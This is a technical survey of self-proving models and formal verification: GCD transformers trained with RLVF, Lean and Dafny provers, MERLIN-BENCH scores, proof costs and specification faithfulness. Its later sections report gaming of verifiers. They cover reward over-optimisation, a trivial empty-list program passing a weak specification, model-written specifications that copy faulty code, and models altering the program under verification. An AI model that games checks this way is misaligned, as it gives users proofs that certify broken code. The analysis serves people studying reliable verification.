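François Charton showed that small transformers can learn to compute greatest common divisors. Amit and colleagues asked whether such a model could also prove its answers to the verifier that checks Bézout coefficients. They trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on number sequences alone. Each question used two numbers up to 10,000, drawn so that one-digit numbers were about as common as four-digit ones. Transcript Learning ran for 100,000 batches of 1,024 sequences, and each evaluation used 1,000 pairs outside the training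 set.

| Training | Correctness | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with annotated steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove answers lowered correctness by about one percentage point. The differences in Verifiability are much larger than would be expected by chance with 1,000 test pairs.

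#### Written steps

The best result came from *annotations*, intermediate steps that the model writes before its proof. For 46 and 39, Euclid's method takes five divisions. With a cutoff of T = 3, the training sequence contains the question, the answer 1, the numbers from the first three divisions, and then the coefficients −11 and 13. When the model is used, a trivial program called the *answer extractor* removes the steps and sends V only the answer and the coefficients. V's work and soundness therefore don't depend on how well the model writes its steps.

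The trained models learned to do more than write out the divisions in Euclid's method. A model that did nothing more could prove its answer only when the method finishes within T steps. Amit and colleagues call the number of steps the *Euclidean depth* of a pair, and they estimated from 100,000 random pairs how often the depth is at most T. At every cutoff, the trained models proved a larger share of answers than that estimate. So they could complete at least some proofs from a partial calculation, although we can't tell from the test how they did it.

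Annotations also show that the convergence theorem explains little of these results. In base 10 with T = 3, they lengthen the model's output for 46 and 39 from 11 tokens to 40. The theorem's bound on the number of transcripts grows with the square of the length, so it becomes about 13 times as large. In the experiment, however, the longer sequences gave far better results from the same number of batches. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives a sufficient number of transcripts, but shorter messages don't necessarily make a proof easier to learn. A trainer can use long annotations for the model and still keep the proof sent to V short.

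#### The choice of number base

The models in the table read and write numbers in base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7. In this base, a number's last digit shows whether it is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, just as the last decimal digit shows whether it is divisible by 2 or 5. Charton had found that models answer correctly more often in bases with more prime factors. Amit and colleagues trained models in 68 bases, 17 each with one, two, three and four distinct prime factors, and found that Verifiability also rises with the number of prime factors. The effect was only a few percentage points, possibly because these models trained on a tenth of the usual data.

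#### What RLVF cost

The gain from RLVF is hard to pin down. The table in the paper gives a rise from 60.3% to 78.3%, the text gives a rise from 40% to 79.3%, and the caption of the training curve gives a starting value of 48%. The gain is thus somewhere between 18 and 39 points, and there was only one run. (Paradise's slides also differ slightly from the paper on annotated training, with 96.7% instead of 96.0%, but that is within the error of a 1,000-pair test.)

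That run took a month and four days on one graphics processor, compared with about 75 minutes for a run with annotated transcripts. It made about eight billion attempts, in four million batches of 2,048 questions, although only 100 million ordered pairs of numbers up to 10,000 exist. The comparison favors Transcript Learning, which could draw on a perfect prover for every question, while RLVF is meant for cases where no such prover is available. Still, RLVF needed this much computation for pairs of small numbers, so it has to start from a far better model to be practical for harder questions.

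### Rewards that need a stored answer

Large language models are better starting points, and developers now routinely train them with rewards from automatic checks. Lambert and colleagues named the approach *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) in November 2024, when they used it to train the language model Tülu 3. Amit and colleagues write that RLVR implements RLVF and adds a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. They count RLVR's success as evidence for their method.

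The update rules are nearly the same. In both, the model generates an attempt, a program judges it, and training makes successful attempts more likely. But the programs often judge different things. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the reward as verify(y, y*), where y is the model's answer and y* is an answer stored in the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), for instance, a program extracts the number the model boxed at the end of its solution and checks that it equals the stored answer. That paper tries to correct for the mistakes of such programs, which reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones.

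If the comparison is exact and y* is correct, the average reward is

Pr[y = F*(x)],

which is correctness and not Verifiability. The transformer that got 98.8% of its divisors right and proved 60.3% of its answers shows the difference. A stored-answer reward would already give it 98.8% of the maximum, and sending better coefficients wouldn't earn it anything more. RLVF with the Bézout verifier would have paid it 60.3%, leaving a strong incentive to improve its proofs.

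The stored answers aren't available when the model is in use. The student with his algebra question has no y* to compare with the 42, so he can rely only on the model's higher average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar divide in research on prover–verifier games, which has mostly used verification to train models, while a verifier checks a self-proving model each time it answers.

Other rewards under the same name come closer to RLVF. *ReSyn* (2026) pairs every training question with its own program V, which checks the proposed solution and returns 1 or 0. Such a program remains useful after training if it can be written for a new question without knowing the solution. A program that checks a timetable for clashes meets this condition, unlike one that contains the correct timetable.

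The closest match, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), trains a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks formal proofs that code meets its specification. Any user who has a specification can run the same verifier on the model's output. The model made eight attempts at each task, and the whole run called the verifier an estimated 199,662 times.

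This reward gives partial credit for code that builds but doesn't verify, to ease the cold start. The average reward therefore doesn't equal the model's Verifiability, since it can rise while the number of verified programs stays the same. The reward rose quickly, but later training showed signs of over-optimisation. The 2026 paper cautions that the reward curves don't establish better verification ability. The fraction of programs accepted would show whether that ability improved, because it estimates Verifiability.

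So the claim by Amit and colleagues holds for the training algorithm but usually not for the guarantee. Paradise is more cautious than the paper. His lecture outline lists this part as "RLVF adoption (sort of)".

### Reusing lemmas

The convergence theorem for Transcript Learning measures a proof by its length in tokens. For long mathematical proofs, how often the same argument recurs may matter more. In *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers*, Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026) study a model that learns from a teacher's successful proofs, as in Transcript Learning. They measure how often the model finds a verified proof within a fixed budget, averaged over a distribution of theorems. This measure is Verifiability for questions that ask for the proof of a given statement.

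In a proof assistant such as Lean, a proof is a series of commands, each of which changes the list of goals still to be proved. At every goal, the student model ranks the possible commands and a search program tries the top k. Let L be the average number of commands in the teacher's proofs. (This L has nothing to do with the gradient bound.) Sonoda and colleagues show that

success rate ≥ 1 − L × (η + c·e^p).

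Here η is the share of the teacher's choices that fall outside its k most likely commands, and e measures how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. The constants c and p depend on how clearly the teacher's top choices stand out from the rest. More training can reduce e but not η, which describes how unpredictable the proofs are.

If the bracketed term equals 0.001, a proof of 100 commands succeeds at least 90% of the time. For a proof of 1,000 commands, the lower bound on the success rate is zero.

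Lemmas can greatly reduce L. Suppose a proof has 20 levels, and the claim at each level uses the claim below it twice. A prover that states each claim as a lemma proves each one once, 20 in all. A *flat* prover, which cannot refer back to earlier results, must write out the lowest argument about half a million times.

In the bounds that Sonoda and colleagues derive, the number of example proofs required for training grows as L raised to the power 1/(pγ), where L is the number of commands in a proof and γ describes how quickly the prediction error falls with more data. If the error falls as 1/√N and p is 1/2, the exponent is 4, so halving the number of commands cuts the required examples by a factor of 16. When flattening makes the proofs exponentially longer, the bounds also require exponentially more examples.

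The result compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that a flat prover needs that much data. It also assumes that the flat prover treats every copy of a goal as new. A language model that recognises a goal it has already solved could avoid much of the penalty, as Sonoda and colleagues acknowledge. The prover that uses lemmas must also predict from the theorem alone which lemmas will help, and its bound subtracts the probability that it gets this wrong. The success rates apply only to theorems that the teacher can prove. If the teacher proves 40% of the theorems in μ, a guarantee of 90% on those is a guarantee of 36% overall.

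### Generating theorems to practise on

Imitation can teach a model only what is in the teacher's proofs, and RLVF teaches it nothing from theorems that are far too hard for it. Some recent systems add a second model, the *conjecturer*, which invents new theorems that the prover can only just prove. The prover attempts them, the verifier picks out the valid proofs, and both models train on the results. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) analyzes when such a loop keeps expanding what the prover can do.

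Chen and Li picture all theorems as points in a network. A line joins two theorems only if every prover in the class considered would succeed on them at nearly the same rate. A prover that has mastered one theorem therefore has a fair chance of proving its neighbours. In the simplest version, the conjecturer steps at random from known theorems to neighbouring ones, and the prover trains on those. Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover can prove then grows exponentially with the number of rounds, provided the network is well connected.

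"Well connected" means that every finite group of theorems has many lines leading out of it compared with the total number of lines at its members. A network that keeps branching like a tree is well connected. For example, if three lines meet at every point, a connected group of n points has n + 2 lines leading out. A single endless row is not well connected, because any stretch of it has only two lines leading out, so the same loop could add only a few theorems per round.

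It is unknown whether real mathematics looks more like the tree or the row. The conjecturer must also be able to list a theorem's neighbours efficiently, but which theorems count as neighbours depends on how every possible prover would perform. Nobody can compute that directly for a class of large language models.

Even exponential growth can be worth little because, as Chen and Li point out, a prover's new theorems may be ever longer arithmetic problems, and existing systems have drifted towards artificially complicated statements. They propose counting how many theorems lie within a few steps of what the prover can already prove, and choosing training theorems that make this number large. A thousand variations on one sum have mostly the same theorems nearby, so they score much lower than a thousand theorems from different fields.

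All of these results concern one fixed verifier. With the methods of Amit and colleagues, each new kind of question needs a new verifier and a separately trained model. Paradise asks whether a single model could instead receive the verifier's description along with the question and prove its answer to any verifier in some broad class. He also asks whether some number computed from the problem and its proof system determines how many samples a self-proving model needs. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is such a number for ordinary yes/no classification, but nobody has found one for learning to prove.

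## Large language models with formal verifiers

A large language model that writes proofs for a proof tool already fits Amit and colleagues' definition of a Self-Proving model. The tool is the verifier V and the proof file is the certificate. The model's Verifiability is the share of questions drawn from μ for which the tool accepts the model's proof. The answer y may be a single word, such as "true" or "unsatisfiable", or a whole program.

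Formal verifiers don't fit the theory perfectly. A tool's running time grows with the length of the proof, so V runs in polynomial time only if the user limits the length of the proof or the time spent checking it. Some true statements also have no proof that a given tool accepts, which limits the Verifiability a model can reach.

### What the tools check

In Lean, the proof assistant mentioned earlier, a file contains statements and their proofs. This line states that Bézout coefficients exist for 212 and 159, and proves it:

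```
theorem bezout : ∃ a b : Int, a * 212 + b * 159 = 53 := ⟨1, -1, by decide⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. The coefficients 1 and −1 come after it, and the command `by decide` makes Lean do the arithmetic. A small core program, the *kernel*, then checks every step of the proof against the rules of logic. With the coefficients 1 and 1, the check fails because the sum is 371. Commands like `decide` can be arbitrarily complicated, because they only construct the steps and the user relies on the kernel to check them.

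Most theorems cover infinitely many cases and need an argument instead of a calculation. *TheoremBench* (2026) lists what a model has to get right, including the choice of lemmas from Lean's library, Mathlib, and the arguments that mathematicians usually leave unstated. Lean has placeholders, such as `sorry`, which let a file compile with parts of the proof missing. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) therefore accepts a file only if it compiles without errors or placeholders and contains the target statement word for word.

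Dafny checks programs. The programmer states what a method must achieve, and Dafny tries to prove that the code always achieves it. Here the `ensures` line is the specification:

```
method Double(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r == 2 * n
{
  r := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n && r == 2 * i
  {
    r := r + 2;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Dafny checks the method without running the loop. If the `invariant` line is missing, it can derive nothing useful about r after the loop, so it rejects the method even though the code is correct. With the line, it checks that the invariant holds at the start, when i and r are both 0, and that each pass preserves it. When the loop stops, i equals n, so the invariant implies that r equals 2n.

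Dafny turns these checks into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. *P³* (2026) contrasts this with Lean, which needs an explicit proof. With Dafny or Verus, a similar verifier for Rust programs, the model writes annotations such as invariants, and the solver tries to complete the proof. The model has less to write than with Lean, but the user has to trust a much larger program, and verification can fail even when the annotations are correct, because the solver runs out of time.

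A DRAT file proves that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment. It lists brackets to add to the formula and, like a resolution proof, ends with the empty bracket. Take this formula:

(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

Two lines are enough, one that adds the bracket (a) and one that adds the empty bracket. To check the first line, the verifier assumes that a is false. Then (a or b) requires b to be true and (a or not b) requires it to be false, so a must be true. With a true, the last two brackets also require b to be both true and false, so the empty bracket follows. DRAT also allows brackets that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

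None of these tools depends on random questions, so s is 0 unless a bug lets a false claim through.

### MERLIN-BENCH

Shu and colleagues wanted to measure the ability to construct proofs separately from skill with one particular tool. Their benchmark, MERLIN-BENCH (November 2026), has 100 cases from 15 problem families in three tiers:

- 36 cases from six families require a single certificate, for example for the largest possible flow through a network.
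- 40 cases from six families require an interactive proof. They include graph non-isomorphism, the sum-check protocol and the layered circuit protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.
- 24 cases use practical tools, with eight each for Lean, Dafny and DRAT.

All six interactive verifiers have a soundness error below 2^-23. Five always accept the honest prover, and the sixth rejects it less than once in ten billion runs.

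The model is an agent that can write and run programs, and it exchanges messages with a verifier on the same computer. It has ten minutes in total, including the time it spends reading the task and waiting for the verdict, and a rejection ends the attempt.

In one Lean case, the agent receives a number n of about 230 digits and must split it into two factors and then find a cube root of another number modulo n. No known method factors an arbitrary number of that size in ten minutes on an ordinary computer. But the generator derives both factors from one hidden number k, and each is close to k³, so n is close to k⁶. The sixth root of n is only about 166 larger than k. An agent that notices this can recover the factors quickly, and the Lean proof is then mostly arithmetic.

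The Dafny cases require small components, such as a method that moves the negative numbers in a list to the front without otherwise changing the order. In the DRAT cases, the formula describes a circuit reaching a bad state within a stated number of steps, so a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable shows that the circuit cannot reach such a state within that many steps.

Shu and colleagues tested ten models, one of them with two different *harnesses* (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work). The table shows the number of cases solved in a single run.

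| Model | Certificates (36) | Interactive proofs (40) | Lean, Dafny, DRAT (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, own harness | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Codex harness | 18 | 7 | 7 | 32 |
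| GLM 5.3 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

Over three runs, Sol solved an average of 62.0 cases (25.0, 21.0 and 16.0 in the three tiers) and Terra solved 41.3 (19.7, 9.3 and 12.3). Shu and colleagues describe the scores as highly reliable. The totals are fairly stable, but Terra's score on the practical tools has a standard deviation of 3.1, a quarter of its average.

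#### How the choice of cases affects the scores

These scores estimate Verifiability on a filtered set of questions. Shu and colleagues kept a case only if Sol could complete the proof in ten minutes when given an explanation of the hidden structure and a reference solution, so scores on an unfiltered set would probably be lower. This filter also favours Sol in the ranking, because it removes any case that another model could finish and Sol could not. A second filter disadvantages the weaker models by removing cases that every model in a weaker comparison group solved. Sol's lead of three cases over Claude 5 Opus is therefore too small to mean much.

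The claims that the agents have to prove are also always true. An agent asked to prove that two graphs are not isomorphic doesn't have to decide whether they are, whereas a self-proving model has to choose its answer first. Shu and colleagues propose a version in which the agent tries to prove both the claim and its negation, and scores only if exactly one proof passes. Nobody would need to know the right answer beforehand, so the benchmark could include open problems. Shu and colleagues haven't used this version for any of their scores.

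#### Why agents fail

In the interactive tier, many failures had little to do with mathematics. Shu and colleagues found protocol or tool errors, such as a badly formatted message or a lost record of the conversation, in 17.5% of Sol's runs and 45.0% of Terra's. These errors occurred in 43.8% of Sol's failed runs and 58.1% of Terra's. Sol had the right method in 8 of its 16 failures, and Terra in 7 of its 31.

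Agents that did well on the first two tiers also tended to do well with Lean, Dafny and DRAT, with a rank correlation of 0.834 across the 11 combinations of model and harness. This alone doesn't show that the tiers measure one common ability, because stronger models could be better at everything. The order of the top three also reverses, from Sol, Opus and Sonnet on the abstract cases to Sonnet, Opus and Sol on the practical ones.

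The agents do much of the proving through programs they write. On 18 of the certificate cases, Sol solved 12 with tools and 2 without, and Terra solved 10 with tools and 2 without. The benchmark therefore measures the Verifiability of the whole agent as a prover, not of the language model alone.

### Theorem proving in Lean

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) connects general-purpose models to Lean through a simple loop. The model edits a proof file, and after each edit it receives Lean's errors and the remaining goals. When the model submits the file, a separate program compares the proof with the original statement and rejects placeholders and added assumptions. After a rejection, a language model summarizes what worked and what didn't, and the loop continues until a proof passes or the budget runs out.

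| Problems | Model | Accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench: undergraduate competition problems | GPT-5.5 | 670 of 672 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 |
| FATE-X: algebra at the level of doctoral exams or above | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 of 100 |
| Research conjectures with known solutions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 of 100 |
| FormalQualBench: theorems at the level of doctoral exams | GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 of 23 |

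These results come from one run per problem. The models may have seen published solutions to the older problems during training, and Moalla and colleagues can't measure how much this helped. Any accepted proof is still valid, but the same model may have a lower Verifiability on new questions. The olympiad problems are probably too recent for this to matter. The system also settled 8 of 236 targets listed as open conjectures (about 3%).

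The longest accepted file, a proof of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem in topology, has 7,124 lines. Sonoda and colleagues' lower bound on a prover's success rate drops to zero well before that length if each command carries even a small risk of error. But their bound applies to a student that imitates a teacher's proofs, whereas these models can read Lean's error messages and repair a failed step.

Sonoda and colleagues also explain why reusable lemmas should help. Several systems require them, including Goedel-Architect, which plans a network of lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them. With the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the simple loop solved 598 PutnamBench problems with one run per problem, while Goedel-Architect solved 597 with four runs per problem and informal proofs as a starting point. The model in the simple loop can also state its own lemmas, so this result isn't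 evidence against them.

#### Attempts and money

Published success rates often count a problem as solved if any one of many attempts passes. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports 93.03% on miniF2F, an older set of competition problems, with 2,048 attempts per problem. The best earlier open model needed 8,192 attempts to reach 92.2%. A prover with a Verifiability of only 0.1% for a single attempt at a problem would still have an 87% chance of solving it in 2,048 independent attempts.

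Repeated attempts are safe here because s is 0, but they still cost money. Moalla and colleagues compare provers by cost because what counts as one attempt varies between systems. One attempt by Goedel-Architect can include 16 revisions of its plan, and one by AxProverBase can include 50 rounds of work.

| Prover on PutnamBench | Share proved | Estimated cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover | 86% | $168 |
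| Aleph Prover, earlier result | 94% | $54 |
| Aleph Prover, final result | 100% | $74 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5, extra attempts on two problems | 100% | $17.86 |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | $6.32 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | $1.08 |

The first two rows come from *Beyond the Library* (2026), and the others from Moalla and colleagues. The two sources use different estimation methods, so small differences mean little. *Beyond the Library* also reports a cost of less than $5 per problem for its own system, but that figure is based on a flat-rate subscription, and the same work would cost far more at metered prices.

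Revising a failed proof with Lean's feedback is usually more cost-effective than starting again. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) compared the two approaches with up to 32 attempts, and revision worked better for every model tested. On five open problems posed by Paul Erdős, Moalla and colleagues found that one long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Reaching at least that rate with three shorter attempts cost $202. At larger budgets, though, repeated attempts reached higher success rates.

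The harness matters as much as the model. With a $20 limit per problem, Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 of 100 PutnamBench problems in the simple loop but only 18 in AxProverBase. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, and 42% of its failed builds stopped because the file imported a missing or misnamed library. The simple loop's file already imports all of Mathlib.

### Manuscripts with and without Lean proofs

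On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it has not made public. Many come with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

If a result has a Lean proof, a reader can check the proof by running the kernel, without having to trust the model. The reader still has to confirm separately that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. If a result has no Lean proof, the reader is in the same position as the student with his 42. If 99% of the 722 manuscripts were correct, about seven would be wrong, and knowing the overall rate wouldn't help a reader identify them.

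Experts can check a manuscript instead, but that takes time. In their introduction, Shu and colleagues contrast two earlier results from OpenAI's models. Nine mathematicians published remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published a Lean formalisation for the claim that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Few fields could find nine experts for each of several hundred manuscripts.

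The lack of a Lean proof, like a rejection, is only weak evidence that a result is wrong. Formalising a manuscript can require definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have, and large projects are difficult for current methods. The simple loop in *h1* works on a single file, while OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes used about 10,000 agents, which exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours.

### Verified code

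Models are often much better at writing correct programs than at proving them correct. VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, has 946 programming problems in Rust with specifications for Verus. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) repeats the benchmark's original results, in which GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92.18% of the problems. In a separate task, the model received a specification with a correct program and only had to add the proof annotations. Verus accepted 13.95% of these proofs.

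In VeriContest, a user who required proofs would have to discard most of GPT-5.5's correct programs or find another prover to annotate them. The small transformer for greatest common divisors also produced more correct answers than proofs, but the gap was narrower.

Other benchmarks give much higher rates. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that the system DafnyPro reaches 86.2% on DafnyBench, where the program is given and the model adds annotations. An earlier tool, dafny-annotator, reached 50.6%. On AlgoVeri, a set of classical algorithms, Shu and colleagues measured 84.4% for Sol and 74.0% for Terra on the Dafny tasks. One number therefore can't describe a model's Verifiability for "code". Because these figures mix different languages, problems and models, they don't show that proofs in Dafny are easier than proofs in Verus.

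*AxDafny* also gives results for competitive programming tasks, which come with time and memory limits. On 100 tasks of medium difficulty, its agent produced 52 programs that Dafny accepted. When these were translated into Python and run on the original tests, only 6 passed. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. The proofs were still valid because the specifications set no limits on time or memory.

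### One model for many verifiers

MERLIN-BENCH comes close to testing Paradise's idea of a single model that can prove its answers to many verifiers. Each agent receives a written specification of the protocol and message format, then must satisfy a verifier it was not specially trained for. Sol's 62 cases show that current agents can already do this fairly often for problems with suitable hidden structure.

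The definition of Verifiability extends easily to multiple verifiers. If a pair (V, x) of a verifier and a question is drawn from some distribution, the model's Verifiability is the probability that V accepts its answer to x. The model can read V's description without weakening soundness. But someone still has to prove that each new verifier is sound, and the average can hide large differences between verifiers. On an extended set of 48 practical cases, 16 for each tool, Sol and Terra each solved 7.7 on average with Dafny. Sol solved 11.3 with Lean and 12.0 with DRAT, while Terra solved 5.3 and 4.3, respectively.

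A generalist prover also has to follow unfamiliar instructions exactly. Shu and colleagues raised Terra's score on the 40 interactive cases from 9 to 14 by giving it a few lines of practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time to submit. An outline of the general method for each problem family produced more near misses but left the score at 9. Advice on how the generator had built the particular instance raised it to 22. Terra could carry out many proofs when given the structure of the instance, but often failed to find it on its own.

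Experience with one group of verifiers may carry over to another. Shu and colleagues had agents write a study guide based on their attempts at the first two tiers, then gave the guide to a fresh agent before it worked on the practical cases. For comparison, other agents received a guide written without such attempts. With guides based on their own attempts, Sol's success rate rose from 64.6% to 72.9% and Terra's from 36.1% to 43.1%. Terra reached 51.4% with Sol's guide. Sol's gain is within the variation between its three runs, and its score on AlgoVeri fell from 84.4% to 83.1%.

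These experiments changed only the text the agents received. Shu and colleagues suggest training models on the same attempts, which would amount to Transcript Learning or RLVF with many verifiers at once. It isn't known whether a model trained this way would also improve with verifiers not used in its training.

### The cost of a proof compared with the answer

The answer to a theorem-proving question is a single bit, true or false, but its proof can run to thousands of lines. The abstract cases in MERLIN-BENCH allow more exact comparisons of answer and proof length. In one network problem, the answer is the number 3,000,000,007, and the certificate lists the flow on each of 18,944 connections and a set of points that shows why no larger flow is possible. In another case, the agent proves that a formula with 44 variables, half under "for all" and half under "there exists", is true. Over 990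 rounds, it sends about 3,000 numbers of up to 61 bits each, or roughly 23 kilobytes to prove a one-bit answer.

The accepted proof is usually a small part of what the model generates. With Gemini 3 Flash, the loop by Moalla and colleagues generated an average of 628,000 tokens per PutnamBench problem. It also processed about 23 million input tokens, mostly repeated text that could be read from a cheaper cache. If the model needed 20,000 tokens of reasoning to answer without a proof, producing a proof would multiply the generated text by about 31. The factor would be far larger for a model that answers without reasoning first.

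The cost also varies widely from problem to problem. The same model proved one problem from the 1972 competition for $0.15, with 20 small edits and one submission. On average it spent $9.00 per problem, or $900 for all 100. It proved 69, which comes to about $13 per accepted proof. The 31 failures could account for up to $620 of the total, because the model could spend up to $20 on each problem. A user therefore pays for a lot of searching that ends in a rejection or no submission.

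Lower reasoning effort can make proofs more expensive. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 89 of the 100 problems at $20.63 each on low effort. On high effort, it proved 99 at $5.34 each, because it produced far fewer failed versions. Newer models have also lowered the cost. On the doctoral-level algebra problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 81 at $113 per problem, while GPT-5.6 Sol proved 90 at $38.

A Lean file, a verified program and a DRAT proof are all certificates, so the search that produces one has to run only once, however many readers check the result.

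## Whether the verifier checks the right thing

Someone who runs Lean on a proof file learns that Lean accepted a proof of one particular formal statement. That statement may not express what the reader has in mind, or Lean may have a bug and accept an invalid proof. Amit and colleagues' definition of soundness assumes that neither happens. Under that definition, an answer is wrong if it disagrees with the ground truth F*, which is taken as given, and the verifier V is a mathematical object rather than software that may have bugs.

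### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the result must be in order. This Dafny program meets that specification:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires that no number in b comes before a smaller one. The program always returns the empty list, which contains no numbers to compare, so the proof is valid and Dafny accepts it even though the program is useless.

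The user might add that b must be as long as a, but a program that returns 0, 0, 0 for the list 3, 1, 2 would still pass. If every number in b must also occur in a, the program can still return 1, 1, 1. The condition `multiset(b) == multiset(a)` works because it requires each number to occur equally often in both lists, which leaves 1, 2, 3 as the only acceptable result.

A specification's assumptions about the input can also be wrong. If the user adds a `requires` line that limits the program to lists of negative length, Dafny accepts any program, because no such list exists.

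Formal statements in mathematics have the same weakness. The Lean line about 212 and 159 states that some integer coefficients produce 53, which is true but doesn't make 53 the greatest common divisor. The same line with 106 in place of 53 is also true, with the coefficients 2 and −2. A faithful statement has to add that 53 divides both numbers. A small slip can also make the formal version of a true claim false. Replacing `Int` with `Nat` excludes negative numbers, so no coefficients produce 53 and even an honest prover would fail.

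The soundness error s doesn't measure any of this. Dafny accepts the empty-list program every time, so repeating the check doesn't help. A model that always wrote this program would have a Verifiability of 1 and would also count as fully correct, because correctness refers to the same F*. Training could make the problem worse, because RLVF reinforces whatever V accepts, and a model is much more likely to find a one-line program by chance than a sorting algorithm with the right invariants.

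### What models write when asked for a specification

Writing a precise specification often takes more effort than verifying the program, according to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), which is a reason to have a model write the specification too. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 500 programming-contest problems, using 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs that people had written for them. A model received a problem description and one program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification for it. The tool Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

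A faithful specification must make the proof fail if the program is faulty. The table gives the results for the models' simplest instructions. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Model | Faithful specifications for the 903 faulty programs | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs accepted (of 500) | Faulty share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 235 (26%) | 33 | 126 | 21% |
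| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 219 (24%) | 69 | 78 | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 222 (25%) | 83 | 73 | 53% |

The benchmark has almost twice as many faulty programs as correct ones. With equal numbers, about 13%, 33% and 39% of the programs with a valid formal proof would be faulty, which is still high. Frama-C made no mistake in these cases, since each program met the specification it came with.

The count of faithful specifications is rough and probably too low. Wang and colleagues classified the specifications automatically by running test cases, which left 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications unclassified, partly because they were complicated. In a sample of 50 of that model's specifications, human reviewers judged 15 faithful, while the automatic method found 7. Wang and colleagues also ran the models with reasoning mode switched off.

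Some of the specifications that let faulty programs through were too weak, like the one for the sorting program. More often, as in 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 cases, the model had described what the faulty code does instead of what the problem asks for. The theory rules out this failure because a person fixes V before the model answers. If the model writes the specification after seeing the program, the program influences the standard that V checks it against.

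The results for correct programs show the same tendency. Across the three models, Frama-C verified 277 of 1,500 programs when the model was given both the problem and the code, but 341 when it was given only the code. One problem is to count the cells in a growing diamond. It starts as a single cell, and each step adds every cell that shares a side with the current shape, which gives 1, 5, 13 and so on. The program correctly returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that requires the result to equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, and Frama-C verified the program immediately. Given the problem as well, it wrote the step-by-step definition, and Frama-C couldn't prove that this agrees with the formula. The specification that passed only repeats the code, so if the code had lacked the "+ 1", a specification copied from it would have passed too.

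Wang and colleagues tried having each model work out the intended behaviour from the description before it looked at the code and revised its draft. Across all three models, this raised the share of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 25% to 29%. They also found that having a model reason about a program in ordinary language predicted whether the program was correct better than these formal proofs did.

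### Testing the specification itself

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods that a verifier had accepted. Language models had written about 95% of them, and older tools wrote the rest. Of all the specifications, 22.7% placed no condition on the method's result. In about another 5.6%, the model had changed the program, so the verifier had checked the changed version instead of the original.

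Many of the other specifications required little of the code. One method swaps the case of a letter and returns every other character unchanged. Its specification requires only that a lowercase letter becomes some capital letter, so a method that turns every lowercase letter into Q would also pass. The specification also excludes inputs such as "+", although the method handles them correctly.

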